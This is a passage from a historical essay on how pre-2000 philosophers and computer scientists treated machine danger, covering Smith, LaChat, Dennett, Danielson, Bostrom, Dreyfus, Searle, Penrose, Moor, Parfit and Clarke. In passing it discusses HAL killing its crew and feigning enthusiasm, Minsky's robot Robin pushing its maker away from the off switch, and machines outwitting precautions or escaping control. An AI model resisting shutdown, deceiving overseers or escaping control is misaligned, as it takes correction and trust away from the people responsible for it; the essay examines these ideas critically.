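*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argued that a machine can also reason perfectly from a bad description of the world. Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and in Stanford's philosophy department, presented the argument at a Budapest symposium on unintentional nuclear war. He began by describing a false alarm.

On 5 October 1960 the American early warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted it because international tensions weren't especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In fact the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. When people first recognised the problem they tried to override the system, but failed because an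 iceberg had cut an undersea cable.

By the 1980s the US Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on program verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program is correct. Smith asked whether a proof would have prevented the false alarm. His answer depends on keeping four things apart, which at Thule would have looked roughly like this:

- **The world** contained missiles, the moon and anything else that reflects radar.
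- **The model** was the designers' simplified picture of the world, in which strong echoes from that direction came from missiles.
- **The specification** said what the system should do, in terms of the model: when such echoes arrive, report an attack.
- **The program** was the list of steps for doing it.

A proof of correctness shows that any machine that follows the program will satisfy the specification. The Thule system could have passed, since it responded to the echoes as it was supposed to, by reporting an attack. The error was in the model, which left out the moon. The designers would have used the same model for both the program and the specification, so comparing the two would never have revealed the omission.

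Smith thought this was true of computers in general. Every model leaves things out, because a model that included everything would be too complicated to use. But a computer that lands a plane or launches a missile acts on the real world, including the parts the model omits. A proof compares two descriptions based on one model, so it can't show that the model fits the world. Smith concluded that a program can be proved correct and still not do what people intend, and he wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

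Smith also used arithmetic to show how a specification can miss its author's intention. Suppose you want a program that splits a number C into factors, and you specify that it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. You prove that the program meets the specification, give it 14 and expect 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. You add that neither number may be 1, and it returns −1 and −14. This is goal misinterpretation, similar to what Wiener had warned of in 1960, although Smith did not cite him.

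People usually come to trust a program by using it for years and fixing it when it fails. Nobody can do that with a missile defence, since the first real test would be a nuclear war. A simulation doesn't help much, because it tests the program only against a model of the world. Smith noted that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned American missile shield, would need at least ten million lines of code, when researchers could prove programs of only a few hundred lines correct. He suggested treaties that would slow the weapons down. He thought AI was about as far from giving computers a sense of responsibility as mosquitoes are from flying to the moon, and he pointed out that responsible people make mistakes too.

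The computer scientist Peter Ladkin (1996) objected in *Limiting Program Verification* that Smith's conclusion was too broad. He argued that a description need not be false because it leaves things out. For example, it can be true that a jacket is red even if nobody mentions its size. Some programs also don't rely on an approximate picture of the world. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small numbers deals only with mathematics, so people can specify exactly what it should do and prove that it does so, provided the hardware works. Ladkin also argued that if we could examine the world only through models, we could never tell whether a model resembled the world.

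Ladkin is right that Smith's conclusion isn't universal. But he allowed that people may be unable to establish exactly whether a missile warning system does what they intend, and Smith had gone to Budapest to talk about such systems. Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, has blamed virtually all accidents involving software on unsafe requirements. Anyone who hoped to prove a superintelligence safe would face a much worse form of Smith's problem, since they would have to specify good behaviour in situations nobody had thought of, and might not get a second attempt.

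### Is it wrong to build a person?

Michael LaChat, who taught at a Methodist seminary in Ohio, was more concerned about what people might do to the machine. His article *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (1986) appeared in *AI Magazine*, so its first readers were AI researchers. He complained that ethicists had said almost nothing about AI and that only a few novelists had taken its moral questions seriously.

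LaChat first argued that an artificial person is possible in principle, because there is no evidence that thought ever happens without a brain, and no reason why other materials could not do what a brain does. To decide whether someone had succeeded, he relied on the Turing test, in which a questioner exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then compared building such a machine with a medical experiment:

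1. If the project succeeds, it produces a person, and that person is the subject of the experiment.
2. The experiment can't be a treatment, because nobody exists beforehand who could benefit from it.
3. Since the Nazi doctors' trials at Nuremberg, medical ethics has put avoiding harm to the subject above benefits to society, and has presumed against experiments that don't treat the subject.
4. Nobody knows what would happen to this subject, and humanity doesn't need the experiment in order to survive.
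5. So trying to build a person is prima facie immoral, meaning that it is wrong unless something outweighs the objection.

LaChat thought the experiment might still be legitimate if the makers could guarantee in advance that the new person would have the same capacities and rights as anyone else. He went through the United Nations' 1948 declaration of human rights to see what this would involve. The declaration forbids slavery, which LaChat suspected was the whole purpose of robotics. It guarantees freedom of movement, which might mean giving the machine legs. It includes a right to marry and found a family, which Frankenstein's monster was denied. LaChat also wondered whether anyone could give a machine the capacity for pain without hurting it. He admitted that some of this was silly, and that consciousness might emerge unexpectedly from a complicated system, in which case it would be too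 late to ask these questions.

The obvious reply is that the experiment wrongs nobody if the machine's life turns out to be worth living, since the machine would otherwise never have existed. Parents take a similar risk whenever they have a child. LaChat answered that the species needs children and that people have learned from long experience how to look after a pregnancy, whereas AI is a luxury with no such history. His point about experience is good, but his point about need is weaker, because most couples have children for reasons other than preserving the species, and we don't usually think that's wrong.

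In a letter published in the magazine (*Letters*, 1986), Roel Wieringa, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, pointed out that there is no Turing test for suffering, because a being can suffer without showing it. A machine's ability to converse well therefore doesn't settle the question LaChat's argument depends on. Wieringa thought that people should not neglect a machine's suffering merely because they can't prove it, and that if they made a lonely creature they would have to keep it company.

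LaChat said little about danger to humans. He observed that Asimov's First Law combines a duty to do no harm with a duty to prevent it, and gives no guidance when a robot can save one person only by injuring another. At the end he acknowledged that we might "eclipse ourselves with our own inventions", and said he was excited either way. Acting on his argument would still have kept Good's machine from being built, but for the machine's sake rather than ours.

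### HAL on trial

If a machine is enough of a person for its makers to wrong it, it might also do wrong itself. Dennett discussed this possibility in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), a chapter in a book about HAL, the computer that murders most of a spaceship's crew in *2001*. He began with a 1981 newspaper report about a Kawasaki factory in Japan, where a faulty robot arm had pushed a repairman against a gear-cutting machine, crushing him to death. Machines kill workers every day, and Dennett wondered why a Philadelphia newspaper had reported this death. He thought it was because readers imagine that a robot might have meant to kill.

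English and American law requires a guilty mind for murder. Dennett took this to involve purposes and beliefs, but no capacity for remorse or any other feeling. He thought some computers already had simple purposes and beliefs. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a game in 1996, it found a winning attack that its designers had not found. People could explain its play only by what it was trying to do and what it had noticed about the board. Dennett therefore credited Deep Blue with the win rather than its designers, just as he would have credited Kasparov rather than Kasparov's teachers if Kasparov had won.

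Daniel Dennett did not think Deep Blue could be guilty of anything, because it can't cheat or reflect on its own habits of play. In his view, moral responsibility requires beliefs about one's own beliefs, desires about one's own desires, and some understanding of human life. HAL seems to have all of these. It says it can't rid itself of a suspicion, and it notices when something is new to it. So a machine like HAL could be a murderer, unless it had one of the excuses we accept from people.

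In a 1996 draft, *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett considered two possible excuses for HAL. It might have had something like an emotional breakdown, which would diminish its responsibility as it does a person's. Or its training might have amounted to brainwashing, which Dennett would test by whether HAL could still change its mind when someone gave it a good reason. He rejected the story's claim that HAL's model of computer never makes mistakes. HAL is supposed to solve problems with rules of thumb, which save time at the risk of error and so must sometimes fail.

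Many philosophers would say that Dennett made it too easy to count a machine as guilty. Saying that Deep Blue wants to win may help us predict its moves, but that is a poor reason to convict anyone. Blaming the machine may also let its makers escape blame. David Stork, who edited the book, wrote in 2020 that for quite some time the guilty mind that matters will belong to a human villain using AI. F. Allan Hanson's *Beyond the skin bag* (2009) discussed theorists who spread responsibility across people and machines acting together.

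Whoever is right, assigning blame after a killing doesn't prevent it. Responsible adults commit murder, so a machine could meet Dennett's conditions for responsibility and still be dangerous. One of his remarks is relevant to prevention. HAL tells the crew that it is enthusiastic about the mission, and Dennett noted that a mind able to say this sincerely can also say it falsely. People dealing with such a machine would therefore need evidence beyond its own assurances.

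### Robots that keep their promises

Peter Danielson, a Canadian philosopher, looked for a reason for a selfish machine to behave well. The robots in *Artificial Morality* (1992) are short computer programs that play games against each other. Their main game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In one version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 2.

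The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational agent should adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who have it too. Danielson agreed, and tested the idea by writing the dispositions as programs. His players can check one another's principles before they move, so a player can choose to cooperate only with those that will cooperate in return. The scores below show how this works for four simple players when each plays one round against every type, including a copy of itself.

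| Player | Rule | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Always cooperates | 4 |
| Amoral player | Always defects | 6 |
| Conditional cooperator | Cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it | 7 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | Cooperates only if the other will cooperate in return and would not do so otherwise | 8 |

The amoral player comes third because it gets only 1 point against every player that can tell it is amoral. Danielson found that his moral robots also did better than amoral ones at Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. He concluded that moral constraint can be rational, and that experiments can test such claims.

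The reciprocal cooperator wins by exploiting the unconditional cooperator, which will cooperate anyway. Danielson titled one chapter "A moral monster?", and readers may well feel that a robot that cheats trusting players hasn't understood morality. His results also depend on the players being able to read each other's principles. A program like Dennett's HAL, which would be good at displaying one principle while acting on another, would do better still.

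Unequal power is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes a superintelligence would cooperate with us out of self-interest. Cooperation is rational in these games because each player has something the other wants. If a machine could take what it needed whatever people did, it would gain nothing by keeping its promises to them. Critics of Gauthier have raised the same objection in the case of animals and severely disabled people, who may have little to bargain with. Danielson's result is more encouraging for a world of many machines with roughly equal powers, provided humans still have something to offer them.

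### Leslie's list of ways to die out

None of these philosophers asked how likely machines were to wipe out humanity. John Leslie, who taught philosophy at the University of Guelph in Canada, did at least mention the possibility. His book *The End of the World* (1996) surveys everything he could think of that might cause human extinction, including nuclear war, asteroids, engineered diseases, physics experiments that go wrong, and bad philosophy. The book is about 300 pages long, and it covers computers in a short entry in the opening list and a few later pages.

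Leslie mentioned three ways computers might destroy us. They might start a nuclear war by mistake, a network that people had come to depend on for survival might break down, or intelligent machines might replace humans, perhaps with our approval. He took Moravec's successor view seriously, and thought that much depended on whether the machines would be conscious. If they weren't, the Earth would be full of clever activity that nobody was there to enjoy. He did not explain how machines might take over, or how their makers could prevent it.

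Much more of the book is about the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter had thought of and Leslie developed. Suppose you give a 5% chance to humanity dying out soon, after 200 billion people have lived, and a 95% chance to its lasting until there have been 200 trillion. You are somewhere among the first hundred billion. If you think of yourself as a random member of the species, you are a thousand times more likely to find yourself this early in the short history than in the long one. The chance that humanity will die out soon then becomes

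(0.05 × 1000) ÷ (0.05 × 1000 + 0.95) ≈ 98%

Philosophers still disagree about this argument. One common reply is that you were a thousand times more likely to exist at all if humanity has a long future, which exactly cancels the effect. Leslie rejected that reply, but he put the chance of extinction within five centuries at about 30%, much lower than the calculation suggests. The argument only multiplies whatever risk of early extinction a person already believes in, so it can't be used to show whether machines are dangerous. Leslie gave no figure for the risk from computers.

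### Bostrom on when, and on how bad

In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student in London, proposed a new kind of philosophy that aims at prediction. He thought rapid progress had made this work urgent, with scientific knowledge doubling every ten to twenty years and computer speed every eighteen months. His examples of suitable problems were the doomsday argument, the puzzle of why we see no signs of aliens, and superintelligence.

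Bostrom listed about twenty questions about superintelligence, and four of them concern control: whether we can know anything about such a machine's motives, whether people could program it in advance to be good, whether it could outwit people who had taken strict precautions, and whether people could use one superintelligence to control another. He didn't try to answer these four in the paper, and researchers still work on all of them. The other questions include whether such machines would like art and whether they would agree with each other about science.

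*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) is almost entirely about timing. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills, and argued that one could well exist within the first third of the twenty-first century. He began with the power of the brain, which he estimated from its parts:

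10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 connections each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second

Moravec had estimated only 10¹⁴, by calculating how much computing it would take to do the retina's job and scaling up to the whole brain. Bostrom used the two figures as a range. The fastest computer of 1997 ran at about 1.5 × 10¹², so speeds had to double about six times to reach the lower figure and sixteen times to reach the higher one. Assuming a doubling every 12 to 18 months, he expected computers to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

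The hardware forecast was good, since supercomputers reached 10¹⁷ operations per second in the second half of the 2010s. Software was the harder part. Bostrom suggested that researchers could copy the brain's basic principles of learning, which neuroscientists might understand well enough within about fifteen years. He blamed AI's slow progress in the 1970s and 1980s on weak computers, so he saw no reason to expect progress to stay slow. The paper gives much less support for this guess about software than for its hardware arithmetic.

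Bostrom raised the danger in the article's closing sentences. He wrote that if there is a way to guarantee that superior machines will never harm people, someone will build them, and that if there is no such guarantee, "they will probably be created nevertheless". Vinge held the same view of competition, but Bostrom gave no argument for it and did not say what the harm might be or how large. He went further that year in Hanson's discussion group, where he described the park-bench machine. So he had thought much more about the danger than his journal article showed, but he was sharing those thoughts mainly with other transhumanists.

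### Who read whom

These philosophers mostly did not read each other on this subject. Smith's notes refer to computer scientists, newspapers and defence reports. LaChat's long list of references includes Wiener, Asimov, Čapek and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who thought AI would fail. It does not include Good, Smith or Dennett. Danielson built on Gauthier and on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had run computer tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The one clear link is between Bostrom and Leslie. Bostrom used Leslie's work on the doomsday argument, and both drew on Moravec.

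Several of these works belonged to literatures on other subjects, but together they did not form one on dangerous machines. Dennett's robots became part of a debate among philosophers about the frame problem. Dennett made the first significant mention of that problem in philosophical writing in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Specialists in program verification were still arguing with Smith eleven years later. The legal scholar Lothar Philipps found that some of Danielson's principles already extended into law. When a philosopher raised a problem that people in an existing field considered part of their subject, others replied and continued the work. Superintelligence belonged to no such field, so there were no specialists ready to answer Bostrom's four questions about control.

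Research on whether machines could have rights had a similar history. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) found that writers on the subject often seemed unaware of each other's work. In a 1985 paper mainly about abortion, the philosopher William Lycan argued that artificial humans could have the same moral rights as we do. Only a year later, LaChat compared building an AI with having an abortion or a child, but did not cite Lycan's paper. Harris found just one publication by anyone else that cited it, and that publication was about abortion.

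## Why did most philosophers of AI not write about danger?

Most philosophers of AI were asking whether a computer could think at all, rather than Bostrom's question. Chalmers observed in 2010 that academics had largely left the intelligence explosion to internet forums, popular books and independent workshops, and suspected that they had avoided it because it seemed speculative. One of the few exceptions he named was a pair of symposia on superintelligent machines that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised in 1999 and 2000.

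The best-known critics of AI were Hubert Dreyfus, John Searle and Roger Penrose, who each argued that computers lack something people have. Dreyfus's and Searle's arguments don't imply that machines could never be a threat, and Penrose's hardly does either, but anyone persuaded by them might easily draw that conclusion.

### Skill without rules

Dreyfus was teaching theories of knowledge at MIT when his students told him that the computer had made those theories obsolete. According to Brey (2001), they had heard that Minsky's laboratory would soon build a machine that could know and perceive on its own. Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, and RAND then hired Dreyfus to evaluate its AI research. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, considers Dreyfus's criticism of AI the most substantive of the field's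 early years.

Dreyfus was attacking symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge and rules explicitly. Two of its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, held that anything with general intelligence works by manipulating symbols according to rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), replied that everyday understanding is mostly skill. A child who plays with water, sand and blocks for several years learns how they behave, but probably not by discovering a theory of liquids and solids. She may remember typical cases and typical ways of handling them.

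A programmer who tries to write this knowledge down has to keep adding rules to explain the earlier ones, because the rules make sense only to someone who already has common sense. The philosopher Edmund Husserl had spent twenty-five years trying to spell out what people take for granted about ordinary objects, and at seventy-five he called the work an "infinite task". The brothers thought that Minsky had unknowingly taken up the same task in the 1970s, when he proposed storing knowledge of typical situations, such as a child's birthday party, in structures with slots for the details. If common sense has no theory behind it, programmers can't capture it in a list of facts and rules, however long.

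The record of symbolic AI supported the brothers. Terry Winograd, who had written a celebrated program that obeyed English commands about toy blocks, lost faith in the approach and began teaching the philosopher Martin Heidegger to computer science students. By the brothers' count, the problem of common sense had blocked progress in symbolic AI for fifteen years. This record doesn't prove that symbolic AI can never work, and the brothers said only that a theory of common sense might not exist.

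If the brothers were right, nobody will build a superintelligence by writing rules. That leaves neural networks, which learn from examples, and the brothers said explicitly that these do not depend on there being a theory of everything a person knows. They doubted that networks would succeed either, and suggested that a network might need a humanlike body, with human needs and emotions, before it could generalise as people do. They gave much less argument for these doubts than for their case against rules, and networks have since acquired a good deal of common sense from text and pictures without such a body.

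One of their doubts about networks also describes a danger. A trainer shows a network some examples and expects it to treat new cases of the same type in the same way. But the examples don't determine what the type is, which was also a problem with Good's plan to teach a machine ethics by example. Someone asked to continue the sequence 1, 2, 4 might answer 8, because each number is double the last, or 7, because the gaps grow by one. The brothers pointed out that when a network gives an unexpected answer, it may have been using a different definition from its trainer's. They treated this as an obstacle to intelligence, but a powerful machine with this fault could behave perfectly on every example and then do something its makers never wanted.

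Dreyfus's argument is also a problem for anyone who hopes to make a machine safe with written rules, as Asimov's engineers did. A rule against harming people would need a full account of what counts as harm, and nobody could write one if common sense can't be written down.

### A machine that understands nothing

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) discussed programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a person who is asked will say no, and Schank's programs could give the same answer. Some AI researchers held that such a program literally understands the story. Searle called this view "strong AI" and tried to refute it with a thought experiment.

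Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones he sends out are answers. Eventually nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, and he still doesn't understand any Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough, by itself, to produce understanding.

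Some researchers at Berkeley replied that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle was assuming that he would notice any understanding that his rule-following produced. Penrose (1990), who opposed strong AI for his own reasons, doubted this. In a summary of his book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he wrote that a program's awareness need not enter the awareness of the person who carries it out.

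It hardly matters for AI risk who is right, because Searle assumed from the start that the machine behaves exactly like something that understands. Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot that could see through a camera and hammer nails. Searle imagined himself inside the robot too. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. He called such a robot an ingenious mechanical dummy. If the rules one day made it swing its hammer at a passer-by, the blow could break the person's skull even though, on Searle's account, the robot intended nothing and the man inside didn't know there was a hammer.

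Searle wrote in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that superintelligent computers killing us, all by themselves, "is not a real danger", because computers literally have no motivation and no agency. Hibbard (2014) quotes the passage in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, replied that the review barely addressed Bostrom's ideas.

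That criticism is fair. A chess computer may not want to win in Searle's sense, but it still picks the moves that lead to winning. Minsky's robot Robin pushed its maker away from the off switch because it could not play chess while switched off. A program needs only a goal and a way of predicting results to behave this way. Searle might answer that the people who wrote the program are the real agents. That would settle whom to blame, but it wouldn't help anyone stop the machine. Chalmers avoids the dispute. He measures intelligence by what a system does, since a machine that acts like a superintelligence will transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

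Searle's argument matters more to the successor view that Moravec defended. Penrose noticed this in his February 1990 review of Moravec's *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books. Penrose wrote that if Searle was right, computers might one day do everything better than people and take over without being conscious. People who had moved into machine bodies, as Moravec recommended, would have left the planet to "insentient robots". So a large educated public could read that a machine without a mind might still take control. Penrose described this future as dismal, but he didn't expect it, because he thought computers had a further limitation.

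### Gödel's theorem and obedient computers

Penrose, a mathematician and physicist at Oxford, based his case on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof. For any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

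A computer program that produces mathematical truths is equivalent to a formal system, so it has a statement like this too. Penrose argued as follows:

1. Suppose that mathematicians recognise truths by following a program. This program is equivalent to some formal system, F.
2. Mathematicians can convince one another with proofs, so in effect they all use the same F.
3. If they knew what F was and trusted it, they could see that its statement G was true. F can't prove G, so F would not be their whole method after all.
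4. F must therefore be so obscure that nobody could ever know it was reliable.
5. But mathematicians build proofs from simple steps that they can see to be right, and do not rely on rules they could never understand.
6. So mathematicians do not recognise truths by following a program.

Penrose concluded that conscious thought depends on physics that no computer can simulate. He expected physicists to find it in the gap between quantum mechanics, which describes very small things, and classical physics, which describes everyday objects such as cricket balls.

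The logician George Boolos objected, in a commentary published with Penrose's summary, that people can see that a system's G is true *if* the system is free of contradictions, but can't always see that it is free of them. They may be able to see this for simple arithmetic, but for the theories that cover nearly all of mathematics they can only hope so. Boolos told of a distinguished set theorist who received an apparent proof that one of his favourite theories contradicted itself, and who could not be certain the proof contained a mistake until he found it on about page 39. Gottlob Frege trusted his own system until June 1902, when a letter from Bertrand Russell showed him a contradiction in it.

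Boolos's objection is strong, because a computer can also prove the "if" version of the statement, so people no longer have a clear advantage. Penrose's argument also assumes that the mathematicians' program never endorses anything false. People make mistakes, and a computer that also makes mistakes is not the perfectly reliable system that step 3 requires.

If Penrose's argument succeeded, it would limit what computers can do as well as what they can understand. In Edge's *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, he extends it to programs that learn from experience, so it would also cover neural networks. In his review of Moravec, he concluded that computers would never achieve real understanding, however fast they became, and that people would continue to provide the guidance.

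But a machine does not have to recognise the truth of G to break into a bank or plan a war. Penrose knew that a computer called Deep Thought had beaten chess grandmasters, mostly by calculating much further ahead than people do. Computers have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, so even in mathematics they can do more than a reader of Penrose might have expected.

In the same review for The New York Review of Books, Penrose discussed Moravec's idea that computer viruses might mutate and evolve by natural selection, outside human control. Moravec's calm about this alarmed him, and he thought it almost inconceivable that anyone could trust such a process. A virus understands nothing, so Penrose's example shows that a program can escape control without the insight he denied to computers.

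Penrose also allowed, in Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, that people who learned to harness the right physics might build a genuinely intelligent device, though it would not be a computer. Chalmers uses this concession against both Penrose and Dreyfus. If the brain relies on unusual physics, or on processes that are not rule-based, engineers might build machines that do the same. Good's argument does not require the first ultraintelligent machine to be an ordinary computer.

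### Computer ethics and the problems people already had

Philosophers in computer ethics, which studies moral questions raised by the use of computers, were much more interested in harm. James Moor's 1985 paper *What Is Computer Ethics?* gave the field its most influential definition. Moor, of Dartmouth College, wrote that a typical problem begins with a "policy vacuum", in which computers let people do something new and there are no rules for it, or only bad ones. Often people also lack the concepts needed to write good ones.

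Moor's first example was the ownership of software. Lawmakers who want to protect a program must first decide what a program is. Copyright fits best if it is the expression of an idea, and a patent fits best if it is a process, but it might also be an idea that nobody can own. Applying an existing moral theory isn't enough to settle this, which is why Moor thought computer ethics deserved to be a field of its own.

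Moor argued that computers would create such problems everywhere, because people can program a computer to do any task they can describe as logical steps from inputs to outputs. Computers also do most of their work out of sight. One programmer stole from a bank by sending the fractions of a cent left over from interest calculations to his own account. American Airlines sold a reservation service that sometimes recommended American's flights over better ones, and a rival airline sued. A group of Milwaukee teenagers used home computers to break into the computer systems of a New York hospital, a California bank and a government nuclear weapons laboratory.

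These cases help explain why privacy, property and responsibility came first. They already had victims, courts had to decide who was liable, and companies wanted to know what they were allowed to do. Professional societies also needed codes of conduct for their members. Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985* (2020) describes a 1985 anthology that opens with eight essays on such codes, followed by a part on responsibility that is mostly about liability. In the last essay of that part, Moor asks whether there are decisions that computers should not make, and answers that people should not let computers decide their basic goals and values.

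Moor's definition does not exclude AI risk. He counted a problem as basic if computers are essential to it and people are unsure both what to do and how to understand the situation, and the problem of superintelligence would qualify. He was also willing to look decades ahead, to executives working from home and a society without cash. But he made these predictions by extending what computers were already doing, and a new ability creates a policy vacuum only once somebody has it or is about to. The philosopher Deborah Johnson still used Moor's idea of a policy vacuum in her 1999 article *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, and the new possibilities she mentions include surveillance and more terrible weapons.

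Moor came nearest to Wiener's and Minsky's worries when he discussed calculations too long for anyone to check. In 1976 mathematicians used more than a thousand hours of computer time to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody could inspect all of the work. Moor pointed out that the military also used computers in deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, and he left open how far to trust them. The computers might be wrong and people might have no time to check the results, but people deciding without computers might do even worse.

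### A war that kills everyone

Historians of ideas about human extinction offer another explanation for the philosophers' silence. Thomas Moynihan argues in *X-Risk* (2020) that for most of history people could hardly conceive of extinction as a permanent loss. Many assumed that nature would produce human beings again, or that other worlds were full of similar creatures. Religious stories about the end of the world did not convey this idea of loss either, because in them the end completes a divine plan. In *Human Extinction* (2023), Émile Torres separates the question of whether humanity could die out from whether this would be bad or wrong. Scientists had good answers to the first question long before more than a few philosophers took up the second.

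The British philosopher Derek Parfit took it up at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before it, and Parfit asked which difference is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

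Most people's answer is correct if only the deaths count. The world had about 4.8 billion people in 1984, so the first war would kill about 4.75 billion and the second only 48 million more. But the survivors of the first war could rebuild. Parfit pointed out that civilisation was only a few thousand years old and that the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion. Suppose that people last for just a million of those years, with 100 million births a year:

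100 million × 1 million = 100 trillion people

That is about 20,000 times the population of 1984, and none of those people will live if the last 1% of humanity dies. Parfit also thought extinction would cut short the arts, the sciences and moral progress, which might have barely begun.

Many philosophers reject the arithmetic because people who never exist can't be deprived of anything. On their view, extinction is bad only because of what it does to the people alive at the time. Torres treats this as one of the main divisions in the ethics of extinction.

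This gap in ethics probably does not explain why philosophers neglected the danger of AI. Every ordinary moral theory condemns killing several billion people, so nobody needs Parfit's view to object to a machine that does it. Good and Vinge also described the danger without any theory of extinction.

Unfamiliarity with the idea of extinction doesn't explain this very well either, since nuclear war had brought extinction into philosophy by the early 1980s. Jonathan Schell's best-selling *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) argued that a nuclear war might cut off all future generations. In 1983 scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the whole planet. Philosophers wrote a great deal about whether it was moral to threaten such a war, and Smith and Moor both discussed the computers that might start one. If philosophers had lacked only the idea of extinction, some of them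 would probably have turned to extinction from AI soon after 1984. Leslie did so in 1996, in a few pages.

The gap in ethics probably did more harm in the debate over machine successors. Moravec's claim that a culture survives if its machines do was about what we lose when humanity ends, and few philosophers were working on that. Parfit's comparison alone is not enough to refute him, because someone who cares about the next billion years of art and science might accept machines as the artists and scientists, at least if they were conscious.

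In the 1980s, philosophers who worried about nuclear war could point to more than 60,000 warheads, but few experts would have supported a worry about superintelligence. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, hardly any experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within a few decades.

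## What technical work on the problem was done before 2000?

A few computer scientists tried to stop machines from doing harm, though they were not thinking about superintelligence. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked other AI researchers to find practical ways of making programs obey Asimov's First Law. They also proposed a definition of harm that a computer could check, which neither Asimov nor Minsky had provided. Very little similar work exists from before 2000. Burden covers those years in a short section on early ideas and mentions no technical work on keeping an AI system from causing damage.

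### Could engineers use the Three Laws?

In December 1993 and January 1994, *IEEE Computer*, a magazine for computing professionals, published Clarke's study of whether the Three Laws could guide real systems. He found that the laws would fail because "human" and "humanity" are hard to define, and for several other reasons.

Asimov's robots can avoid only the harm they know about. In one of his novels, somebody tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve the milk. The drinker dies of poisoning, though neither robot knew it was hurting anyone.

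A robot also has to use judgment, because almost everything it does carries some risk to somebody. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie knocks the breath out of a little girl as he snatches her from the path of a tractor. That choice is easy, but a robot might also have to weigh a likely small injury to one person against an unlikely serious injury to another, and the First Law includes no rule for doing so.

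Somebody would also have to check that every robot had the complete laws. In another story, officials obtain robots that may not injure people but don't have to save them. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it.

Even laws that worked perfectly might become a problem later, because people's values change. Clarke expected a machine's values to be scattered through its software, making them hard to find and replace. Scrapping the old robots would also be hard, since the Third Law requires them to protect themselves.

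Clarke tried to repair the laws by adding others that the stories take for granted. One forbids a robot to act unless the laws govern its actions. Another forbids a robot to help make a robot that the laws don't govern. Others set up a chain of command among robots. Every addition made the laws more complicated, and Clarke thought that a real set would need to come from a political process, which he expected to produce "fuzzy generalities" that no programmer could use.

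His evidence comes from Asimov's stories, which can't show how often a set of rules would fail in practice. Asimov was pleased that the laws were ambiguous enough to keep supplying him with plots, so anyone who surveys the stories will find the laws failing repeatedly. But a reader can judge the examples of the poisoned milk and the falling weight without believing the rest of the plot, and neither example depends on a positronic brain.

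Clarke mostly proposed things for people to do. He wanted professional societies to revise their codes of ethics and legislators to decide in advance who would be liable for damage caused by a robot. He also wanted people to keep any decision that calls for common sense, and hoped for machines that complement human intelligence. This was good advice for the owner of an automated warehouse, but it didn't give researchers a problem to solve. Scopus, a database of academic publications, records 78 citations of the second part of Clarke's paper, or fewer than three a year.

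### Why a planner deletes your thesis

Weld and Etzioni, who worked at the University of Washington, posed a problem for researchers in terms of planning, a standard branch of symbolic AI. A planner starts with a description of the world, a goal, and a list of possible actions with each action's requirements and effects. It then searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. Any such sequence counts as a success, whatever else it changes.

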